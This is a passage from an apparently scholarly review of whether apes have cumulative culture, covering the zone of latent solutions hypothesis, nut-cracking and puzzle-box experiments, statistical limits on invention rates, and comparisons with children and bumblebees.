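Another misreading treats latent solutions as instincts. Haidle and Schlaudt (2020) objected that the hypothesis revived the old idea of fixed, innate behaviour. They also argued that it depended on tests of wholly naive animals, which do not exist because every ape grows up in some social setting. Bandini, Reeves and colleagues (2021) replied in *Clarifying Misconceptions of the Zone of Latent Solutions Hypothesis* that latent solutions develop from genes, environment and individual thinking together, and that the thinking may be complex. An ape can work out how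 to crack a nut without having a gene for nut cracking. The tests can also use apes that grew up with others, because an ape has to be naive only about the skill in question, meaning that it has never seen the skill or been trained in it.

Bandini and colleagues also allow for what they call a grey zone, in which an ape that has worked out one skill may be better placed to discover a second. A community could then build up skills in sequence without copying any of them. This matters for the tool sets of Goualougo, where a chimpanzee that already fishes for termites with a stem might go on to discover how to use the stout stick, even if a chimpanzee that started with neither skill would hardly ever discover both.

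### Tests with naive apes

The strong form of the hypothesis, as Bandini and Tennie state it, predicts that every behaviour of wild apes will reappear in at least some naive members of the same species. Researchers check this with baseline tests, which give naive animals the materials for a skill and a reason to use them, but no demonstration. If an animal then performs the skill, copying cannot be necessary to acquire it.

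Bandini and Tennie accept a single success as enough evidence that apes can invent a complex skill such as nut-cracking without a model, because an ape is very unlikely to crack a nut by accident. For a simpler skill, such as a particular way of using a stick, they ask for two animals to succeed independently.

Bandini and Tennie applied this stricter standard to algae scooping. Chimpanzees at Bossou use a stalk to lift floating algae from ponds, turning the wrist as they lift. The researchers tested 14 chimpanzees in two separate groups at a British zoo, where keepers confirmed that none had met a similar task. They floated hardened bread crusts in a container of water just outside the mesh and left bamboo sticks inside. In each group, one female began scooping out the bread during the first ten-minute session, one after 6 minutes 23 seconds and the other after 7 minutes 9 seconds. Both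 turned the wrist as field workers had described.

Only the first success in each group counted, because the others could then learn by watching. The zoo chimpanzees also showed some of the variety seen in the wild. At Bossou, chimpanzees grip the stick in different ways, and some eat straight from it while others use their fingers. The two zoo females between them showed all of these variants, which field workers had suggested chimpanzees might learn by watching.

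The test covered only part of the wild skill. The females didn't have to discover that algae are edible, or break off a stalk and strip its leaves. Bandini and Tennie left these steps out because chimpanzees in many places prepare sticks, and because learning what to eat doesn't involve copying actions. That is reasonable for a skill with one tool, but a skill can be hard to put together even when each part is easy, so a better test for accumulation is whether naive apes will combine tools. Tennie and colleagues cite a finding by Bernstein-Kurtycz and colleagues that zoo chimpanzees could spontaneously use a tool set, though the animals tended to persist with methods that had worked before. This makes it less plausible that every tool set in the wild depends on copying, but it doesn't establish that a chimpanzee could invent the particular set at Goualougo, with its frayed brush.

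Nut cracking is among the hardest skills wild apes have, since it takes precision and persistence through many failures. Nobody has reported wild orangutans cracking nuts with tools, which makes captive ones good subjects. In *Naïve orangutans (Pongo abelii and Pongo pygmaeus) individually acquire nut-cracking*, Bandini, Grossmann and colleagues (2021) gave four females at Leipzig Zoo macadamia nuts, two wooden hammers and a heavy block with hollows in the top to use as an anvil.

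The three adults opened the nuts with their teeth. Padana, a ten-year-old, mostly failed at this, and from her second session she tipped up the heavy block and dropped or rolled it onto the nuts. The experimenters then fixed the block in place. Within 12 minutes she had picked up one of the hammers, and over four sessions she used it to open 19 of 20 nuts. Afterwards the adults watched her do it and had hammers of their own, but they kept using their teeth. Their method worked, so they had little reason to invent or copy another.

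Bandini and colleagues also published an experiment that Martina Funk carried out with eight orangutans at Zürich Zoo in 1983 and 1984. In each of three groups, one animal used a wooden hammer to crack Coula nuts in the first session, and over the next six sessions seven of the eight hammered at nuts. Funk made no video, and the sound recordings are lost. Two of the three orangutans that cracked nuts in the first session came from the wild, so nobody knows their full history.

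Even so, at least one kind of great ape can evidently invent nut cracking with a hammer, which makes it more plausible that chimpanzees can too but doesn't prove it. Padana's task was easier in one respect, because she could pound nuts on a hard floor, whereas a chimpanzee on soft forest soil has to find an anvil.

### The argument over nut cracking at Nimba

The evidence is weaker for chimpanzees. Nearly all the communities that crack nuts live in West Africa, and *Do Chimpanzees Use Weight to Select Hammer Tools?* notes that nuts, stones and suitable roots are also available in places where chimpanzees don't use them. In 2006 researchers reported nut cracking in Cameroon, 1,700 kilometres from the West African communities, which would imply that chimpanzees invented it twice. But according to *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*, the researchers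 inferred the nut cracking from sounds and from tools that people may have left.

That study offered nuts and hammers to 13 naive chimpanzees, first without help and then with increasing social information, ending with a full demonstration by a person. None of them cracked a nut with a tool, so the test provided no support for either invention or copying. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a chimpanzee called Mawa cracked nuts without a demonstration, so quickly that the researchers assumed Mawa had done it before. Padana's 12 minutes suggest that quick success is not reliable evidence of past experience.

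Koops, Soumah and colleagues (2022) tested a wild chimpanzee community that does not crack nuts, at Seringbara in the Nimba Mountains of Guinea, and reported the results in *Field experiments find no evidence that chimpanzee nut cracking can be independently innovated*. They set out four arrangements in turn: palm nuts with stones, a bunch of palm fruit, palm nuts already cracked open, and Coula nuts with stones. Parties of chimpanzees visited 35 times and explored the materials 11 times, but no chimpanzee cracked a nut.

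The apes' failure here is evidence for a more human-like culture, because if a chimpanzee can't invent nut cracking by itself, those that crack nuts must have learned it from others, much as people learn most of their skills. The University of Zurich's *Cracking Chimpanzee Culture* quotes Koops as seeing "greater continuity between chimpanzee and human cultural evolution" than researchers usually assume. In her view, the human capacity for cumulative culture may go back to an ancestor we share with chimpanzees.

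Tennie and Call (2023), in *Unmotivated Subjects Cannot Provide Interpretable Data*, raised two objections. The first was about motivation, since an ape that doesn't want the kernel has no reason to open the shell. The second was about age. Wild chimpanzees at Bossou start to crack nuts between the ages of three and a half and six, and those that miss this period seem never to learn. If such a sensitive period exists, the failures of older animals are not evidence of what younger ones could invent.

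Koops had already addressed motivation when the study came out. AFP's *Copy or innovate?* (2022) reports that her team thought it unlikely that the Nimba chimpanzees were uninterested in a new food, since chimpanzees in neighbouring areas crack nuts. She also stressed that the experiments were long and involved a wild community of normal size, but agreed that testing other communities would be interesting. The comparison with the neighbours is weak because young chimpanzees learn much of what to eat by watching their elders, so a community with no habit of eating kernels may not recognise them as food.

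Koops, Biro and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate knowledge of wild chimpanzee behavior ('know-what') and field experimental protocols ('know-how')*, replied that such tests require close knowledge of wild chimpanzees and field methods. They also wrote that the 2022 study had shown that nut cracking is not a latent solution. This was a stronger claim than the study's own summary, which described the results only as "consistent with" social learning. Tennie and Call (2024), in *Refocusing the Debate*, answered that both of their objections still stood, and that the Nimba chimpanzees had clearly not been motivated to get the kernels.

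The objection about motivation is stronger than the one about age. Koops's third arrangement could be used to test it, because an ape needs no skill to eat from a nut that is already open. Experimenters could first find out which chimpanzees eat free kernels, and then count only those animals. The argument from age is weaker because two of the orangutans that first hammered nuts at Zürich were about 22 and 30 years old, although orangutans may differ from chimpanzees in this. Young chimpanzees do seem more likely than adults to invent skills, since much of the tool use that Bădescu and colleagues saw among the young at Ngogo differed from that of adults.

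Tennie and Call's objections also create a problem for their own side. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that every wild skill will reappear in naive apes. If its defenders can blame any failure on low motivation or the wrong age, no experiment can count against it. They would need to specify in advance which animals should succeed and how much time they should be given.

### How much a failure to invent can prove

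The rarer inventions are, the more time is needed. Suppose apes invent a skill at an average rate *r* per ape-year, where an ape-year is one year in which one animal has the materials and wants the reward. The probability of seeing no invention in *T* ape-years is e^(−*rT*). If no ape invents the skill in that time, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of *r* at which this probability drops to 5 per cent, which is very nearly 3/*T* (the "rule of three" in statistics).

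If no ape invents the skill in 20 ape-years, the upper bound on the rate of invention is 3/20, or 0.15 per ape-year. Eighty chimpanzees with access to a task for three months would provide 20 ape-years of exposure. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* describes a sanctuary experiment of about this size, in which no chimpanzee solved a puzzle-box unaided but 14 of 66 later learned the solution from trained companions.

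Suppose the true rate is one invention per 10,000 ape-years. An experiment lasting 20 ape-years would miss the invention 99.8 per cent of the time. But a community of 50 apes lives through 10,000 ape-years in two centuries, which gives it about a 63 per cent chance of at least one invention. One is enough to establish the habit if the other apes can pick it up. To bring the upper bound on the rate down to 1 in 10,000, experimenters would have to watch for 30,000 ape-years without seeing an invention.

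A failed test can't show that a skill is impossible to invent. Some chimpanzees crack nuts, so either one chimpanzee invented the whole skill or several in succession each contributed a part.

Rare invention is also a problem for the zone of latent solutions hypothesis. If young apes at Bossou typically take about five years to start cracking nuts, their rate is about 0.2 per ape-year. If the unaided rate is really as low as 1 in 10,000 ape-years, growing up among nut-crackers would have to raise it 2,000-fold. Defenders of the hypothesis would have to attribute the whole increase to handy stones, discarded shells, an acquired taste for kernels and plenty of time to practise. It would be simpler to suppose that the young learn some of the technique from their elders.

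Baseline tests can help distinguish between these explanations because they give apes some of the same assistance. As Bandini and colleagues acknowledge, an experimenter who puts nuts beside a hammer in an otherwise empty room has already drawn the ape's attention to the right objects. If young apes that like the kernels still failed over a long period, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis. Twenty ape-years of failure would not be enough, because they would still be compatible with a rate of 0.15 inventions per ape a year, at which just over half of all youngsters would invent the skill within five years.

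These calculations assume that the animals are motivated and act independently, which is often not the case. The two females who scooped bread at the British zoo kept the others away from the container, so most of the 14 had little chance to invent anything. If only youngsters can learn a skill, and they make up a tenth of the group, only two of every 20 ape-years come from animals that could learn it, and the upper bound rises to 1.5.

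If each of the 35 visits at Nimba was an independent trial, the upper bound on the chance that a visiting party invents nut cracking is about 8 per cent. Counting only the 11 visits in which the chimpanzees explored the materials raises it to about 24 per cent. The same animals may have come back several times, which would weaken both bounds. If Tennie and Call are right that the chimpanzees didn't want the kernels, the visits can't be used to set a bound.

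If young chimpanzees that were eager for the food failed for much longer, that would be good evidence that chimpanzees need something from others to crack nuts. It would not show that they need to copy actions, because seeing a cracked shell under a stone might be enough.

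## Do apes copy how a thing is done?

A young chimpanzee at Bossou sees cracked shells, the stones beside them and adults pounding nuts, and any of these could help it learn. To find out whether apes copy the pounding itself, experimenters have to separate the form of an action from everything else an onlooker can learn from.

### Two methods for one device

In the two-action design, experimenters teach different methods for the same task to different animals, then see which method onlookers adopt. In the best-known example, published in 2005, Andrew Whiten, Victoria Horner and Frans de Waal gave captive chimpanzees a device called the pan-pipes, in which a block inside a pipe held back food. A chimpanzee could free the food by using a stick to poke the block backwards or lift it. The researchers trained a high-ranking female from one group to poke and one from another group to lift, then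 returned them to their groups. Most of their companions learned to get the food, and most used the method they had seen. In a third group, which had no trained female, no chimpanzee succeeded.

If each chimpanzee had solved the problem alone, the two groups should have shown about the same mix of poking and lifting. Researchers who think apes copy methods take the difference between the groups as evidence that the chimpanzees copied the method they used.

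Tennie, Call and Tomasello dispute this in *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*. They cite a later study in which chimpanzees came up with both methods without having seen either, so the demonstration may have influenced only which method an observer found first. An ape that looks at where the demonstrator inserted the stick could find the same method by trial and error. Chimpanzees with one working solution are often reluctant to try another, so a slight initial bias could become a lasting difference between groups.

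The design also makes it hard to separate imitation from emulation. A chimpanzee that sees the block rise may try to raise it without attending to the model's movements. Researchers have tested this with "ghost" experiments, in which the device moves with nobody working it. According to *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development*, seeing another individual act helps onlookers learn the more elaborate tasks. This suggests emulation isn't the whole explanation, though a chimpanzee may simply watch a companion more closely than a machine.

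The pan-pipes experiment is good evidence that social learning can maintain two distinct local methods. Like the local habits of wild chimpanzees, though, it is weak evidence about accumulation.

### Useless steps

An observer that cares only about the result has no reason to copy a step that does nothing. Horner and Whiten used this in another 2005 experiment, with young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. A person pushed a stick into a hole in the top of a box, then into a hole in the front, and got some food out. A barrier inside the box made the first step pointless. The chimpanzees tended to copy both steps when the box was opaque, but mostly skipped the first when it was transparent and they could see the barrier. Three- and four-year-old children copied both steps with either box.

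Psychologists call the children's behaviour over-imitation. Moore describes the chimpanzees' shortcut as rational, but copying every step is safer when a learner can't see which ones matter. Many human techniques, such as removing the poison from a root, resemble the opaque box in this way. The chimpanzees also repeated the useless step when they couldn't see how the box worked. They may therefore be able to copy a short sequence when they have a reason to, unless the stick merely drew their attention to the top hole.

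In 2018, Zanna Clay and Tennie reported a starker contrast, between bonobos and young children. *Evaluating the influence of action- and subject-specific factors on chimpanzee action copying* (Motes-Rodrigo, Mundry and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. A person made various useless movements, some familiar to bonobos and some not, before taking a reward out of an object. None of the 46 bonobos copied any of the movements, while children readily copied such movements. The children were watching a member of their own species and the bonobos were not, which may account for part of the gap but is unlikely to explain why no bonobo copied at all.

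Moore also cites a finding that children copied how a difficult knot was tied and chimpanzees did not. The order of the loops is hard to work out from a finished knot, so a learner who attends only to results will struggle to reproduce it.

### Movements without a result

Tennie, Call and Tomasello tried to remove results from the demonstration by using movements that had no effect on any object. They worked with wild-born chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. Nobody had raised these chimpanzees as human children or trained them to imitate. The researchers taught the dominant male to perform an arbitrary movement and rewarded him for it in front of the others. In some tests he directed the movement at an apparatus that never moved, and in others at a person he was begging from. The onlookers could then earn food in the same way.

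In one study, all but one of the chimpanzees failed to copy even a movement that chimpanzees already make. The one that succeeded then failed to copy a novel movement in several settings. Tomasello and others had found a similar result in an earlier study. Two trained females begged by raising their arms above their heads, running their hands along a fence or placing their heads against it, and none of the chimpanzees that watched them took up the gestures.

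Researchers call it contextual imitation when an ape repeats a movement it already knows in a new situation, and production imitation when a learner acquires a movement it could not make before. Only production imitation adds new movements, and Tennie, Call and Tomasello argue that a culture limited to contextual imitation would soon stop growing.

That argument is strong for dance and sign language, where the movement is all there is to learn. It is weaker for tools, because a new technique may consist of familiar movements in a new order, and a learner can study the marks a tool leaves. Chimpanzees may also see no point in copying a gesture that has no visible connection with food. At least one chimpanzee, though, seems to have registered the movements themselves. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* describes a youngster that watched another chimpanzee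 crack nuts and made the same movements at the same time, sometimes almost in step, with neither a hammer nor a nut. This could not have been emulation, because the youngster's movements could not reproduce the result.

Parrots did better than chimpanzees in a comparable test. In *Third-party imitation is not restricted to humans*, Haldar, Hernández Sánchez and colleagues (2025), including Tennie, let six blue-throated macaws watch a trained macaw respond to a person's hand signals with five movements, such as lifting a leg or spinning round. A second person then gave the onlookers the same signals. They learned about four of the five responses on average, not counting a seventh onlooker that learned nothing and was left out. Five macaws that received the signals and rewards without a demonstration learned about two. The movements were all already in the birds' repertoire, so this was contextual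 imitation. It shows that a species can copy movements from its companions without anything like human technology.

### Apes that people have raised or trained

Some apes have copied far more than the chimpanzees of Ngamba Island. In the "Do as I do" procedure, a trainer rewards an ape for reproducing a set of movements on request, then presents new ones. Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues summarise results from three chimpanzees. Two young ones trained for three and a half months on 15 movements, after which one copied 13 of 48 new movements and the other copied 17. The third trained for seven months and copied 27 per cent of 45 new movements.

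Apes trained or raised by humans show what is possible after unusual experience, and both sides accept that these apes copied something. Sceptics doubt that such cases tell us much about ape culture, because wild chimpanzees have no trainers or human foster families. The training may also create part of the ability to copy. Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues note that it alters white-matter connections in apes' brains.

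It is also hard to prove that a movement is new to the animal. Richard Byrne and Joanne Tanner showed a human-raised gorilla seven movements that gorillas don't ordinarily make, and she matched five with varying accuracy. By the usual standards, this would have counted as production imitation. But the researchers had films of her spanning five and a half years, and found that she had already made the movements she matched most closely. Few other researchers could check an animal's past so thoroughly, so some movements reported as novel may not have been new to the animal.

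Apes raised by humans don't reliably copy tool techniques either. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* reports that nearly all the researchers who showed these apes novel actions on objects got mixed or negative results. In one study, five chimpanzees reproduced fewer than 5 per cent of these actions on their first attempt.

One study, by Tomas Persson and colleagues, did report widespread copying without training. The team watched five zoo chimpanzees interact with visitors and concluded that each species copied the other in almost 10 per cent of its actions. Four of the five chimpanzees had been partly raised by people. The team made no video recordings and had no record of the chimpanzees' usual behaviour, so an apparent copy could have been an old habit. Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues repeated the study at a German zoo with cameras, 50 first-time visitors and a list of the chimpanzees'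 usual behaviours. In a separate experiment, keepers demonstrated six movements each to 14 chimpanzees, half of them raised by people. The researchers found so few matches that they couldn't run the statistical analysis they had planned.

Untrained apes seldom copy movements for their own sake. To learn whether they can copy a useful technique, researchers needed a task with a worthwhile reward and a solution the apes would not find on their own.

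### A puzzle-box at Chimfunshi

Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues set such a task for 66 chimpanzees in two groups at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia, and describe it in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. Call, one of the colleagues, had helped propose the zone of latent solutions hypothesis and so had reason to want a demanding test.

The box worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open and put the ball into a hole in the drawer. When the drawer slid back, the box released a few peanuts. The chimpanzee then had to find another ball, which gave lower-ranking animals a turn at the box.

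For three months, the researchers left a box in each group's forested enclosure with about 75 balls scattered around it. The chimpanzees could see and smell the peanuts. In the first week, each group broke the lid off its box and ate what was inside, so they wanted the food. They hit the box with balls and pulled at the drawer, van Leeuwen told Scientific American (*Scientists Thought Only Humans Learn Complex Behaviors from Others. They Were Wrong*). They had found some parts of the solution, but none of them combined these by putting a ball in the drawer. The boxes stayed for another eight months, and although nobody monitored them closely, the keepers never found a ball inside.

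The researchers then chose a confident adult female from each group and trained her out of sight of the others. Training took about eight 20-minute sessions, during which the keepers pointed out the drawer and the balls and demonstrated the whole sequence. Afterwards each female used the box in front of her group, in 39 two-hour sessions over two months. Together, the two females solved it more than 5,000 times.

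Fourteen other chimpanzees learned to work the box. Each had been close by for at least nine successes before its own first, and most for many more. A conference abstract of the same title reports that 28 of 110 chimpanzees in five groups learned.

Many other chimpanzees watched often but never learned. Individuals varied greatly even within one family in the first group. Renate, the grown daughter of the trained female, Rita, was beside a successful chimpanzee 406 times but never solved the box. Renate's daughter Rachel, not yet five when the study began, solved it after nine observations and went on to do so 926 times. Rita's son Rusty watched 252 successes and solved the box once.

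### What the order of learning shows

Fourteen successes after none would be persuasive by itself if nothing else had changed. The researchers also wanted to know whether the chimpanzees that had watched more learned sooner. They used network-based diffusion analysis, the method that other researchers had applied to moss-sponging at Sonso. In simplified form, it treats each animal's rate of learning at a given moment as

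baseline rate × (1 + *s* × *n*)

where *n* is the number of successes that the animal has watched so far, and *s* measures how much each one helps. If *s* is zero, watching makes no difference, and the order in which animals learn should be unrelated to what they have seen. If *s* is large, those that have watched most should tend to learn first. The analysis finds the values of *s* that best fit the order observed.

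The researchers could not estimate an upper limit on *s* from the data, but the lower limit of its 95 per cent interval was 0.461. At that value, a middle-ranking female of average age that had watched ten successes would learn 5.61 times as fast (1 + 10 × 0.461) as one that had watched none. Using the full model, which also lets the unaided rate vary with age, sex and rank, the researchers estimated that social transmission accounted for 18.5 to 100 per cent of the learning events. At the lower end, two or three of the 14 chimpanzees would have learned socially.

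The interval is so wide partly because the analysis uses only the order in which animals learned and leaves out the three months in which none succeeded. Based on those three months, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about two unaided solutions expected in the following two months. If the task was equally hard in both phases, the order of learning and the early failure together make it very unlikely that most of the 14 worked out the solution alone.

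A more detailed analysis divided learning into two steps, starting to handle the box and then solving it. Enhancement could easily speed up the first step, because a companion eating at the box makes the box more interesting. An effect on the second step would suggest that onlookers learned something about the solution. The supplement to *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* reports effects on both steps, but the evidence for the second was only "reasonable". The interval for that effect excluded zero in the 11 best-fitting versions of the model and included it in 23 of the others. The statistical evidence that the chimpanzees learned how to work the box is therefore weaker than the evidence that they learned socially at all.

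### What else changed between the two phases

In the first phase, the box stood in the enclosure and worked automatically. In the second, the researchers attached it to the mesh beside the indoor quarters, where a person threw balls to the chimpanzees and put in the rewards by hand. They did this because they needed to refill the box often and to record who had watched whom. They also changed the reward from several peanuts to one, and later to a corn puff, because the chimpanzees were fighting over the peanuts.

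These changes could have made the solution easier to find. A person who throws in a ball draws attention to it, and some chimpanzees may have come to see the task as trading a ball for food. The less attractive reward probably had the opposite effect. The experiment's most serious weakness is that no group went through the second phase without a trained model, so we can't tell how many chimpanzees would have solved the relocated box by themselves. A third group with no model could have fixed this.

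The order in which the chimpanzees learned only partly makes up for the missing group. The researchers counted an observation whenever a chimpanzee was within 1.5 metres of a success, whether or not it was looking. A chimpanzee that spends more time near the box will be present for more successes and have more chances to experiment, so the analysis could attribute some learning to watching when it came from practice.

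The most likely explanation is still that most of the 14 learned by watching. But they might have learned only that a ball goes into the drawer and that food comes out, then found their own way of holding the drawer open, which would be emulation. The researchers write at one point that the chimpanzees seem to have copied know-how, and at another that later studies will have to establish whether they did. The more cautious statement fits the design better, because the box had only one solution. Every learner had to end up doing much the same thing as the model, whether or not it had copied the model's technique.

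De Waal told Scientific American that he hoped the debate over whether chimpanzees can learn new skills from one another "is now over". But in Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, van Leeuwen himself called the work "only one study" and said he suspected the main reasons for the cultural gap between chimpanzees and humans lay elsewhere.

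### When bumblebees pass the test

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) published a very similar result for an insect, in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, on the same day the chimpanzee experiment appeared. They built a small box with sugar solution under a lid. To reach the solution, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid.

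Three colonies of bees had access to closed boxes for three hours a day without a demonstrator, two of them for 12 days and one for 24. No bee opened a box. The researchers could train bees to push the blue tab only by putting a temporary reward under it. They then paired trained bees with 15 naive ones for 30 to 40 foraging sessions. Five of the 15 learned to open the box, although they had never received a reward for the first push. Two of the five opened ten or more boxes when they later foraged alone.

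The five bees that learned all had demonstrators that "squeezed" between the tabs, pushing both in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes learned. Naive bees often walked right behind the demonstrator, close enough to touch it. Bridges and colleagues point out that a bee following a squeezing demonstrator would squeeze too, so it could reproduce the technique without imitating. Following also brought it straight from the blue tab to the sugar, which may have let it connect the two.

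An animal can therefore learn from a companion what it fails to discover alone, without imitating the companion. Success at Chimfunshi can't by itself establish imitation either. The chimpanzees probably couldn't use the bees' shortcut, because they had to wait for the demonstrator to leave before using the box, but they may have had other shortcuts.

The comparison also shows that this kind of test measures the gap between what an animal can discover and what it can learn from others. A species that invents little will fail to invent even simple things, so a task that takes two pushes is enough to test a bee. Defenders of the zone of latent solutions are interested in know-how that an individual could not realistically invent in a lifetime, and by that standard the bees' test was stricter. Bumblebees forage for about eight days on average, and the longest control lasted 24 days, whereas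 the three months of the chimpanzees' test are a small fraction of a chimpanzee's life.

Bumblebees have no known cumulative culture. In temperate regions, their colonies last less than a year, and the young queens that survive have little chance to learn from experienced foragers. If bees can learn a skill they could not invent themselves, this ability is clearly not enough to produce cumulative culture, which also requires a source of improvements and learners who are present to acquire them.

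### Grass in the ear

Enhancement usually needs help from trial and error, in which a reward shapes what the learner does. If a habit has no practical use and brings no reward, those who doubt that apes copy have a harder time explaining why several animals end up doing the same odd thing.

In 2010, a female chimpanzee called Julie at the Chimfunshi sanctuary began leaving grass in one ear. The habit spread through most of her group and continued after her death. *Chimpanzees socially learn non-instrumental behaviour from conspecifics* (van Leeuwen, Bryon and colleagues, 2025) reports that it appeared in a small, unrelated group at the same sanctuary in August 2023. The researchers first saw a male called Juma do it, and four others followed within a week. Eleven days after they first saw him do this, Juma left grass hanging from his rectum instead. Five more of the group's eight chimpanzees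 did the same within six weeks. During about 1,100 hours of observation, the researchers saw only two of the 136 chimpanzees in the other seven groups with either habit. Both were males in Julie's old group who still wore grass in their ears.

Grass and sticks are available to chimpanzees nearly everywhere, so chimpanzees have had many chances to invent these habits, yet the habits are extremely rare. Their sudden appearance in several members of one group makes independent invention implausible. The statistical analysis adds little to this argument. Its network was based only on which chimpanzees lived in the same group, so the analysis could confirm that the habits were concentrated in one group but not that individuals learned from those they had watched. Something that affected the whole group, such as irritated ears, might produce the same pattern, though neither the researchers nor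 the sanctuary's vets saw any symptoms.

It is less clear that the chimpanzees copied know-how. Picking up grass and poking it into things are familiar actions, and van Leeuwen and colleagues think that seeing another chimpanzee do them probably prompted the onlookers to do the same. If so, the habits are closer to contextual imitation than to learning a new movement. The habits still show that chimpanzees sometimes take up a companion's behaviour with no food at stake, which Clay and Tennie's bonobos never did. One difference is that the chimpanzees lived with the animals they followed, while the bonobos watched a person.

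Tennie's group appears to have published no direct reply to the puzzle-box experiment. Tennie and colleagues did not discuss it in their 2025 article on stone tools, where they maintained that apes "rarely, if ever" spontaneously learn from others what no individual could realistically invent. They could defend this claim by arguing that three months is too short a trial, or that the chimpanzees learned which objects to use and worked out the rest. Van Leeuwen and colleagues object to the second kind of argument. They write that sceptics assume enhancement and similar processes are simpler than copying, but that nobody has measured how much cognition each requires.

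Combining the two main designs would address most of these doubts. Researchers could build a box that opens by either of two sequences, neither of which naive chimpanzees discover. They would then train a model for each of two groups, each in a different sequence. A third group would get the same box in the same place, with the same people present, but no model. If the onlookers in the first two groups adopted their model's sequence and the third group still failed, the chimpanzees would have learned from others how to do something they had not worked out for themselves.

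## Can apes improve on a skill they have learned?

When chimpanzees at Chimfunshi learned to work the peanut box from a trained companion, they had no other method to give up. Cumulative learning usually requires giving one up, because an improvement tends to appear in a community whose members already have a method that works, and it lasts only if some of them switch to it. Apes might therefore copy well without their technology improving, if each of them stops learning once it can get the food.

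### Honey and peanuts

In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and the question of cumulative culture*, Marshall-Pescini and Whiten (2008) tested whether 11 chimpanzees aged two to seven at the Ngamba Island sanctuary could improve on a learned skill. The researchers filled small pots with honey and peanuts. A chimpanzee could slide open a trapdoor in the lid, dip in a rod and lick off a little honey. In a second method, called probing, it could use the rod to push in a bolt on the side, then put the rod through the trapdoor and lever up the whole lid to get all the honey and the peanuts. Probing included the movements of dipping, so a chimpanzee that could already dip only had to add pushing in the bolt and levering up the lid.

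In three hours alone with the pots, two of the 11 chimpanzees discovered dipping, and one of them, a male called Mawa, also probed once. After a familiar person demonstrated dipping, all five chimpanzees aged three or over were doing it. The same person then demonstrated probing to these five more than 200 times. Mawa switched to probing, but the other four kept dipping.

To check whether probing was simply too hard, the researchers gave three other young chimpanzees pots that held only peanuts, which made dipping useless. Two of the three worked out probing without a demonstration. Marshall-Pescini and Whiten concluded tentatively that chimpanzees become stuck on the first technique they learn. They suggested that chimpanzees copy when they are dissatisfied, not whenever they see something better. The first rule requires an animal only to notice that it is doing badly, while the second requires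 it to compare its own results with another animal's.

The check is weaker than it looks because young chimpanzees without a dipping habit evidently don't always discover probing. Three of the five older chimpanzees in the main experiment had no method before the demonstrations began, and none of them discovered probing in three hours. The experiment also had no group that watched probing without first learning to dip, so it is hard to tell whether the habit held the four back or whether they would have learned little from the demonstrations anyway.

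### A puzzle-box in three stages

*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known experiment on the subject. The researchers gave the same puzzle-box, scaled to size, to capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and nursery children aged three and four. In the first stage, sliding a door aside uncovered a low-grade reward. In the second, pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and in the third, turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The animals got carrot, apple and grape in that order, and the children got increasingly attractive stickers. Each stage had two equivalent solutions, and two players could work side by side.

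| | Participants | Time with the box | Stopped at stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capuchins | One group of about 20, tested in two years | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |
| Chimpanzees without a trained model | 33, in four groups | 30 hours per group | 4 | 1 |
| Children | 35, in eight groups | 2.5 hours per group | 4 | 15 |

Of the remaining children, eight solved only the first stage and eight solved nothing. One group largely ignored the box after a boy dropped his sticker cup. Throwing and chasing the cup became a game that spread to every child in the group.

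The children treated the box as a shared task. Dean and colleagues counted 23 cases of direct instruction, all spoken ("push that button there") and about a third accompanied by gestures. They also counted 215 occasions when children gave away stickers they had won, while no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave away food. After watching another child at the box, children repeated that child's actions more often than they did something different. Chimpanzees and capuchins showed no such tendency.

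Children who solved more of the task tended to have more of this support. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two rankings match perfectly, a child's progress correlated at 0.60 with the instruction it received, at 0.54 with the gifts it received and at 0.41 with how much it matched others' actions. Every child who reached the last stage had at least one of these forms of support, whereas seven of the eight who solved nothing had none. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture requires a package of imitation, generosity and teaching through language. They thought it unlikely that success caused the support, since the child who teaches or gives is not the child who learns.

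In their own data, children also did better the more often others took stickers from them. This correlation, at 0.80, was stronger than those for instruction, gifts or matching, yet losing stickers is not a plausible way to learn. Children who win more stickers have more to lose, and those who spend a long time at the box will probably also hear more advice there. This is a reason for caution about the correlations with instruction, gifts and matching.

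### Children who solved the box alone

Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, ran a control that the original experiment lacked. They gave the same box to 35 children of the same ages, one at a time, for up to 20 minutes. Nine reached the final stage with nobody to copy, teach them or share with them, so children did not need social support to solve this box. Similarly, Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, found that chains of people could improve baskets without teaching or imitation.

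More children solved the first stage in groups (27 of 35) than alone (16 of 35). Of those who solved it, about 56 per cent went on to the last stage in both conditions (15 of 27 in groups and 9 of 16 alone). Reindl and colleagues suggest that being in a group mainly encouraged children to start.

According to Dean and colleagues, all but one of the chimpanzees solved the first stage. They fell behind the children at the later stages, where children did about as well alone as together. Much of the species difference on this box may therefore come from how individuals explore and solve problems, and less from teaching and imitation than the original conclusion implies. The comparison is imperfect because an adult encouraged the lone children and had told them that the stickers got better.

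When the 2012 experiment came out, Victoria Horner, whose work with Whiten showed chimpanzees skipping useless steps, objected that the data did not show cumulative culture to be totally absent in chimpanzees. She told Discover that it must be extremely rare in other species if it exists (*Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*).

### When chimpanzees do switch

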